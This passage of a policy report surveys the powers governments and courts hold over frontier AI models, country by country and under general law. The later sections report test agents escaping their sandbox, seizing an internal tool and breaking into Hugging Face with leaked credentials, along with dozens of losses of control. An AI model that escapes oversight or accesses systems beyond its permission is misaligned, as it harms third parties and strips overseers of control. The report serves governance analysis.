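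Much AI activity falls outside the registry. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so training, research and internal tools need no registration. The Measures regulate services, so a company that only posts a model's weights for download can reasonably argue that it isn't providing one. Most updates don't appear in the registry either. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, although R1 was a new kind of model for the company, trained to reason at length before answering.

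### How far dangerous capabilities have entered the rules

Research by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The tests reflect this goal by grading a chatbot's answers to single questions, so officials learn little from them about whether the same model could break into a network when working as an agent. The pass marks would also be far too lenient for questions about weapons, because a model can pass while answering one forbidden question in twenty, and one good answer might be enough for someone building a weapon.

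TC260-003 mentions dangerous capabilities but sets no test or pass mark for them. It tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first national cybersecurity statute to include a clause on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis for writing rules but places no specific duty on developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a small sum for a large developer.

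TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is soft law, provides more of the detail. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a "toolbox". Version 2.0 followed a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 kept the Communist Party's focus on content but showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 2.0 pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and calls for a national system of safety assessment. It also recommends grading AI systems by their intelligence and scale of use, and giving humans a "circuit breaker" to stop them. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, and the same month China's AI regulator warned of loss of control and of AI's use in biology,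 according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI.

TC260 made agents a priority in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report in which the committee proposed eight new standards, including one on security testing for agents. The report mostly covers everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also suggests limits on how independently an agent may act. The binding AI rules that took effect in July 2026 instead cover chatbots that imitate human companions.

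Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent the larger dangers are. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If that finding is right, registration has not forced developers to add adequate safeguards.

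### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) took comments until 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December.

Parts of the draft directly target dangerous capabilities. It would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. According to a ministry spokesperson in *Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), non-state actors could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure, and the aim is to keep AI under human control. Other entries protect state secrets and industrial advantage. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the legal category for the data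 most important to national security, and of powerful agents built for defence or central government work. Some chip design technology would need a licence.

The draft also restricts large models in general. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, reports that a model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

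- at least 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in California's SB 53
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, though which models make the top ten depends on whose ranking the ministry uses. Agents have separate thresholds, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose accurately among 200 tools.

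The definition of an export matters as much as the thresholds. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology itself would stay in China. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as using the company's own overseas cloud, would receive automatic licences. The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite view of hosted models in its June letter to Anthropic.

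The controls are lenient on open models. They do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as the company applies. This makes commercial sense, since Chinese developers have gained users around the world by releasing weights for free. But it is a weak safety measure, because an automatic licence leaves officials little time to test a model before its weights are released.

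The announcement already requires a company to register with the commerce ministry before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. This interim rule applies until the final list takes effect. The company must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Companies must also register exports already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The announcement requires only registration and does not mention permission, although some headlines described the two companies' registration as approval.

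### What the authorities have enforced

The largest enforcement figures come from the CAC's campaigns to clean up the internet. The first phase of its 2026 campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal content, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 products. These are the regulator's own totals, and "dealt with" can mean anything from correcting a product to removing it.

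Individual penalties tend to be small. In 2024 a district office of the regulator in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced prohibited content, and suspended its text generator for 15 days. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. They defer to the penalties in other laws and, where those laws don't cover a violation, allow warnings and suspensions. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have fined a developer, or withdrawn a model, because of a dangerous capability.

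The state has acted much more forcefully over the ownership of AI companies. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a maker of AI agents, for at least $2 billion. Although Manus had moved from China to Singapore, the Chinese state planner's security review office prohibited the deal in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus said it was independent again.

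### Does China already have approval before release?

Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that China already has a way to control the release of AI models. The government decides what evidence it wants, the company assembles it, and the product launches after passing an assessment. The requirements are public, unlike those in the secret American framework, so companies can plan for them. Regulators could add questions about hacking or autonomy to the existing assessment without a new legal theory.

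Chinese regulators don't currently seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* finds no sign that they do, and notes that Kimi K3 was released with open weights in July, apparently without close scrutiny. Hogue-Spears places that model near the top on coding and agentic tasks. China does approve public services before launch, but it mostly reviews their content, so calling this a licensing system for dangerous models would imply tests that nobody is known to have run.

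Informal control may go further than the written rules. Developers talk to regulators regularly, and ChinaTalk's writers think a company with an unusually powerful model would probably quietly seek approval rather than risk a crackdown. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The writers disagree about what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. One gives a 65% chance that trusted institutions would get it first, while another thinks the state would most likely keep it secret.

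Informal control depends on what developers disclose, as does the EU AI Office's dialogue with providers. The Interim Measures cover only models offered to the public, so they would not apply if a Chinese laboratory's unreleased prototype escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. A general AI law could cover such cases. China's state planner called in July for faster work on one, and by October Chinese legal experts had written their own drafts.

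## What powers do other countries and regions hold?

Most governments have to deal with frontier models built by companies in the United States or China, and their responses vary widely. Britain tests models expertly, but without an AI statute to support the tests. South Korea has a binding law with very small fines, and Japan has a law that mainly promotes AI. Germany is setting up a testing institute, but the EU holds the enforcement powers. The table shows what each country's authorities could do about a dangerous model under laws written for AI.

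| Country | Demand information or access | Order the developer to stop | Fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, developers give access voluntarily | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes, through data requests and inspections | Yes, if the developer is violating the AI Basic Act | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| Japan | It can investigate but can't fine a company that refuses to help | No, only guidance and advice | No |
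| Germany | Not through its institute, but the EU's AI Office can | Not through its institute, but the European Commission can | Not through its institute, but the European Commission can |

### Britain tests models without a statute

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting earlier that year, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The institute now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

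Leading developers let the institute test models before release. Its staff measure what a model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering fixes or further training of its classifiers. Anthropic said the same month that work with the British and American institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. In both cases the company decided what to fix, and the institute could not have delayed the release if the company had done nothing.

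The AI Security Institute's tests also inform the government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026, after the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that models were becoming able to do hacking work that previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

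Such findings go out of date quickly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in the institute's tests up to December 2025 had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In the evaluation seven months later, the institute identified 19 events where models had gone beyond the test's scope.

The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to a set of American organisations. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a White House request that both OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.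 A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. They seem to count from 24 September, when the press first reported the White House request. If the institute received Mythos 5.1 at the same time as other models, it had waited at least a month.

### Britain's promised legislation

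Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after Labour won, Britain still has no such law.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. Ministers cannot require access to a model, control how a developer uses it internally, demand a report of an incident or halt a release. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which would cover published weights. It recommends a package of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

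The government's own plans are narrower. In October it said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A duty to report near misses could cover events like the unapproved messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, which the European and Californian definitions probably exclude. But the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents the bill mainly as protection for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The duty might therefore apply to the organisations that an AI agent attacks but not to the company that built the agent.

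In the same announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system", but he had no power to compel them. At the end of November the institute told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's response was mainly international. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) reports that Burnham will push for global safeguards before the G20 summit he hosts in Manchester in November 2027.

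### South Korea has a binding law and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model qualifies only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, represents the state of the art, and is capable of widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that any model above its compute threshold qualifies. The Korean conditions leave developers more room to argue that a model is not covered. They also exclude small specialised models, even dangerous ones.

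The developer of a model that meets all three must run a risk management programme for the model's whole life. A group independent of the development and marketing teams must assess the risks, and the developer must update the assessments every quarter. The developer must also send documentation of its safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT within three months of determining that the model qualifies.

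The law also requires a developer to report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, submit an initial response report within a week and report how it resolved the matter within 15 days. The ministry's examples of safety incidents, given in its guidelines, include loss of control, harmful outputs and leaks of personal data. The event must still have a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, so a harmless escape might not qualify. Even so, Korea's definition comes closer to covering the Hugging Face intrusion than California's does.

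Korea also has an unusual rule for people who modify models. Anyone whose fine-tuning changes a system's risk profile can become responsible for the safety duties, which almost never happens under the EU's compute test. The rule is sensible in principle, but to enforce it the ministry would first have to identify who modified the model.

Korea's law covers foreign companies whose AI affects users in Korea. A company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. However, the act defines a developer as a company that develops and provides AI, so an American laboratory that keeps a prototype to itself would have a good argument that the act doesn't apply to it.

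The ministry can request data, inspect companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about a fiftieth of the maximum under California's SB 53. Under Article 43 of the act, the ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its safety duties only after the developer has disobeyed an order. For a frontier developer, the order matters far more than the fine, because ignoring it would mean openly defying the government of a large market.

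None of this has had a real test, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. Lawyers differ on what the period covers. Eichen writes that it delays only fines and that the ministry can still issue orders. The law firm Shin & Kim writes that it also delays investigations and corrective orders, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* also reports that officials will not investigate during it. Most likely, the ministry has the power to investigate but has chosen not to use it. The grace period will last until at least late January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

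At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was unclear who owes which duties under Korea's Basic Act, according to *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim, 2026). Kang added that the Act lacks procedures for assigning liability and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident. The government plans to fill such gaps by amending the Basic Act and existing laws where it can. *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) reports that the government will write separate laws only for areas such as defence and security.

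### Japan relies on guidance and publicity

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Most of it concerns research, skills and a national plan for AI. It sets no compute threshold, creates no category of frontier models and requires no approval before release.

Article 16 of the act requires the government to investigate cases where improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests. The government can then give the company guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. If a developer refused to hand over a model for testing, or released one that officials considered dangerous, the government could not use the act to make it comply.

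Japan's government can publish its findings, and officials have said this may include naming a company. This pressure works best on companies that sell to Japanese businesses and ministries, because those customers care about official disapproval. It would work less well on a foreign developer that has few Japanese customers or has already published its model's weights. Japan also has an AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, which writes guidance on testing but cannot block a model.

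### Germany's institute and its disputed scope

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI institute, and the government announced its start in Berlin on 31 August. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it began as a "virtual" institution that draws on staff at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The institute will advise the German government and test models, but it has no regulatory mandate. The EU's AI Office and national market authorities enforce the law.

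The dispute is about which dangers Germany's AI security institute should study. The Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. Outside proposals would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control. The digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and staff. It also wants the institute to assess the opportunities of AI, which could take specialists away from work on dangerous capabilities. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds the task of examining whether German law is adequate for a crisis.

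The institute's legal form matters for its quality. Pralle and colleagues suggest a limited company owned by the federal government, which could have more freedom over pay than an ordinary agency. Interest groups want the institute clearly separate from regulators so that developers will trust it. Both agencies that currently supply its staff are regulators, so a developer might reasonably wonder whether what it tells the institute could be used for enforcement.

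Although the institute lacks powers, it could still be useful to Europe as a whole. The AI Office can demand access to a model but has few people who can test one. If German specialists could do that work, the office could make better use of its legal powers. The institute and the office were already in contact by August, but nothing published so far gives the institute a formal role in the office's evaluations.

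### Regional bodies and other countries

The two main regional instruments outside Europe contain no enforceable duties on frontier models. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 to cover generative AI. The guide recommends practices such as risk assessment and human oversight, but it is voluntary for companies and governments. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, mainly urges member states to develop their own AI policies, skills and infrastructure. Neither organisation has an AI regulator that could test a model or order its withdrawal.

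Vietnam has gone further than ASEAN's guide with its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. The law is not specific to frontier models, and its value will depend on whether officials can recognise a dangerous capability before it causes an incident. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks of AI and propose a national incident database, but they rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

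### Does voluntary access give better information?

Supporters of the British approach argue that developers tell a trusted partner more than they tell a regulator. An engineer can discuss a half-finished safeguard with the institute without fear of a fine. The institute has tested models since 2023, whereas the EU's AI Office is not publicly known to have used its power to evaluate one. On the evidence so far, the voluntary system has produced far more knowledge about dangerous capabilities.

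But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal compulsion. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and South Korea's ministry has suspended its own. The British institute also has more money and specialists than most of its counterparts, which may explain much of its success. In July it warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A well-funded regulator with legal powers might do just as well.

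Voluntary access also lets the developer choose what to show. The parliamentary committee notes that cooperation does not guarantee pre-release access or disclosure of incidents. In September, voluntary access failed because another government asked the companies to stop providing it, even though the institute had done nothing to offend them. Voluntary access is probably better for routine work on models that a developer is happy to share, but legal powers matter when the developer has something to hide. A country can have both, and a British law could give the institute a right of access that it would rarely need to use. If the government also made the institute a regulator, however, the institute might lose some of the openness it now enjoys.

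### How much leverage does a country without a leading developer have?

The events of 2026 are good evidence that such a country has little power. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June, Britain asked for an exemption. Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). A smaller country could expect to have less influence than Britain, which is a close US ally, has perhaps the world's best public testers and hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind, although that company's parent is American.

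Still, a government can set conditions on access to its market even if it has no AI developer at home. The EU's only notable frontier contender is Mistral, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's Code of Practice and answer its letters. South Korea requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative whom its officials can contact. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government guidance for exporters, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching there. The threat to exclude a product is stronger when the market is large, so the EU has more leverage than Vietnam. Smaller countries could gain some of this leverage by adopting common rules, but ASEAN and the African Union have not tried to do so for frontier models.

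Some countries also control parts of the supply chain. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Withholding either would hurt a developer far more than a fine of 30 million won. But it would also hurt the country's own exporters and its relations with Washington, and slow every developer that needs the chips. That makes it a poor way to deal with one dangerous model.

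Expertise also gives the British institute influence. Developers have reason to want its tests, which find faults that their own staff have missed, and access returned in October after talks with the companies and the US government. The institute can influence how a developer protects a model, but the September episode suggests that it has little influence over the government of the country where the developer is based.

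None of this leverage does much to control published model weights, which Chinese developers increasingly release, as the committee's report notes. A government can forbid local companies to use such a model, but people abroad can still use it to attack the country's hospitals and ministries.

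## Can regulators and courts act under laws not written for AI models?

AI developers also have to obey general laws. "No law has an AI exemption," the American privacy group EPIC wrote after Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Regulators have used such laws to block chatbots within days. But each of these laws addresses a particular kind of harm. A data protection authority can act when a company mishandles personal data, an online safety regulator can act when illegal content spreads, and a court can usually act when somebody has suffered damage. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but has not yet done so, may involve none of these.

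### Data protection

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked the service in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models, did not inform the people whose data it used and did not check users' ages. OpenAI added privacy notices, an opt-out from training and an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

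The fine came much later, on 2 November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. The violations included training without a legal basis and failing to inform users, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). A Rome court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

The court annulled the decision on a single point of jurisdiction, according to the news site PPC Land, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, so any national authority could act against it. EU law normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment, and OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine. Cross-Border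 Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action on generative AI under EU data protection law.

Italy moved even faster against DeepSeek. The Garante asked the Chinese company on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy commission sent its own questions the next day, and on 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The app returned on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

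Neither action affected DeepSeek's published weights, which people in both countries could still download and run without sending any data to the developer.

### Grok and online platform law

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Both restored access within a few weeks, after X promised safeguards.

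The European Commission opened an investigation of X later that month under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X has published three annual risk reports. None mentions Grok, though one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not decided the case by early December. Its previous case against X took two years to produce a €120 million fine.

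Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. When the case began, Britain's Online Safety Act covered chatbots only in some circumstances, such as when users could share the output with each other on the same service. That made it easier to investigate what appeared on X than what people created privately in the separate Grok app.

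California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent Grok's developer, xAI, a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. X had announced limits on Grok's image editing earlier that week. The state would have to go to court to enforce the letter. Victims have since sued xAI, according to their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. In France, prosecutors searched X's offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that also covers Grok.

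Platform law would be much less useful against a dangerous capability. It regulates services that spread content to the public, and a model that writes malware for one customer does not do that. Officials also need a specialist test to find out whether a model can design a pathogen, whereas they can recognise an illegal image by looking at it.

### What a victim would have to prove

The hacking incidents of 2026 raise a different kind of claim, because models entered the computers of companies that had no dealings with the test. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage that the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

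B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning and had not switched it on for these tests. B was therefore probably small, which would help a victim like Hugging Face.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and in this field it is lax. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers control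 models under test mainly through other AI systems or through instructions in the prompt.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on whether a machine escaped on its own or an engineer misconfigured the test. An engineer's mistake would make a negligence claim easier, because it is a plain failure of care. The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle, because American and English courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, such as staff time spent on an investigation.

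Under product liability law, a victim has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is still in dispute. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, which the group's lawyers filed against Character.AI in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. OpenAI is now arguing in federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

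The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But only individuals can claim, and a maker can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. A claim by a company hacked by an unreleased prototype would fail for both reasons.

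### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

Computer misuse statutes fit the attack on Hugging Face better, but they require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Some of OpenAI's agents did reason that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", according to METR's report on the attack, but a model is not a legal person. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, though none is known to have attributed a model's knowledge to its developer.

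*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. California's anti-hacking law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes it to be accessed.

LASST bases its claim about OpenAI's knowledge on a timeline in the complaint, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents had reached the internet through an internal software tool by 26 May, and they seized control of that tool on 26 June. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. By 10 July, agents were using leaked credentials against Hugging Face. OpenAI had reason to expect another escape when it resumed the tests, but the statute requires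 knowledge, and knowing of a risk may not be enough. The same claim would be much weaker against Anthropic, which believed that its tests had no internet connection.

AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, prevents developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot make that argument about its agents. The law leaves other defences intact, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and LASST still has to prove every element of the hacking claim.

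LASST was not hacked, so it also has to show its own injury. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is seeking an order forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not joined the suit. No ruling is publicly known.

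Prosecutors have brought no known charges over the attack. OpenAI does face a criminal investigation in Florida over a fatal shooting, according to a campaigner quoted by the Economic Security Project.

### The states' lawsuits

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, largely avoids the question of intent to hack. It claims unfair competition over what OpenAI told the public about its testing, and public nuisance over a continuing danger, which a judge can order a company to remove. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

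The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per loss of control, the total would be small:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Courts can also count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, which could make the total thousands of times larger. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The important request for safety is an order to change how the company runs its tests.

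Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. On 28 September it asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). This motion comes closer than any other action under general law to controlling capability, because an order would apply before the next model had hurt anyone. But the judge would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail without a statutory definition. No ruling on the motion is publicly known.

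### Causation and harms too large to pay

Causation should be fairly easy to prove in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has published an account of what its agents did. Proving it is much harder when a person misuses a model. The Florida case in which OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product concerns a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs include a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack. OpenAI also argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. After an attack with a biological weapon, a developer could add that the attacker would have found the same help in a textbook or another company's model.

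Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would reject a $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm to others. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working court to hear a claim.

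### Which orders came fastest, and which lasted

| Action | First order or restriction | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Block, 30 March 2023 | 10 days from the breach | Lifted after four weeks, when OpenAI made changes |
| Italy, ChatGPT | €15 million fine, 2 November 2024 | 19 months from the breach | Annulled, March 2026 |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Block, 30 January 2025 | 2 days from the first questions | No successful appeal publicly known |
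| South Korea, DeepSeek | Downloads suspended, 15 February 2025 | 15 days from the first questions | Ended after ten weeks |
| EU and UK, X over Grok | None known | More than ten months so far | No decision known |
| LASST and California, OpenAI | None known | Lawsuits 70 and 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure | No ruling known |

Temporary orders to stop a service came fastest by far. EU data protection law lets an authority impose one before it has finished investigating, as long as a violation is plausible. The companies could also end most of these orders with modest changes, so they had little reason to fight them in court.

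That is also why the cases offer little evidence of which orders survive an appeal. Nobody is known to have challenged the quick blocks successfully. The Rome court annulled the Italian fine over jurisdiction alone, so another regulator could still win on the same facts. A block aimed at a dangerous capability would probably meet more resistance, because a developer can add an age check in a month but may not know how to remove a model's ability to hack.

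## Which international agreements on AI already exist, and what do they bind states to do?

No treaty in force requires a state to test, restrict or withdraw an AI model. The closest binding rules are the older bans on biological and chemical weapons, which apply whether or not the maker used AI. The first treaty written for AI, from the Council of Europe, has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Almost everything else governments have agreed about frontier models consists of non-binding standards or promises to continue discussions.

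| Agreement | Legal force | Could it make anyone stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
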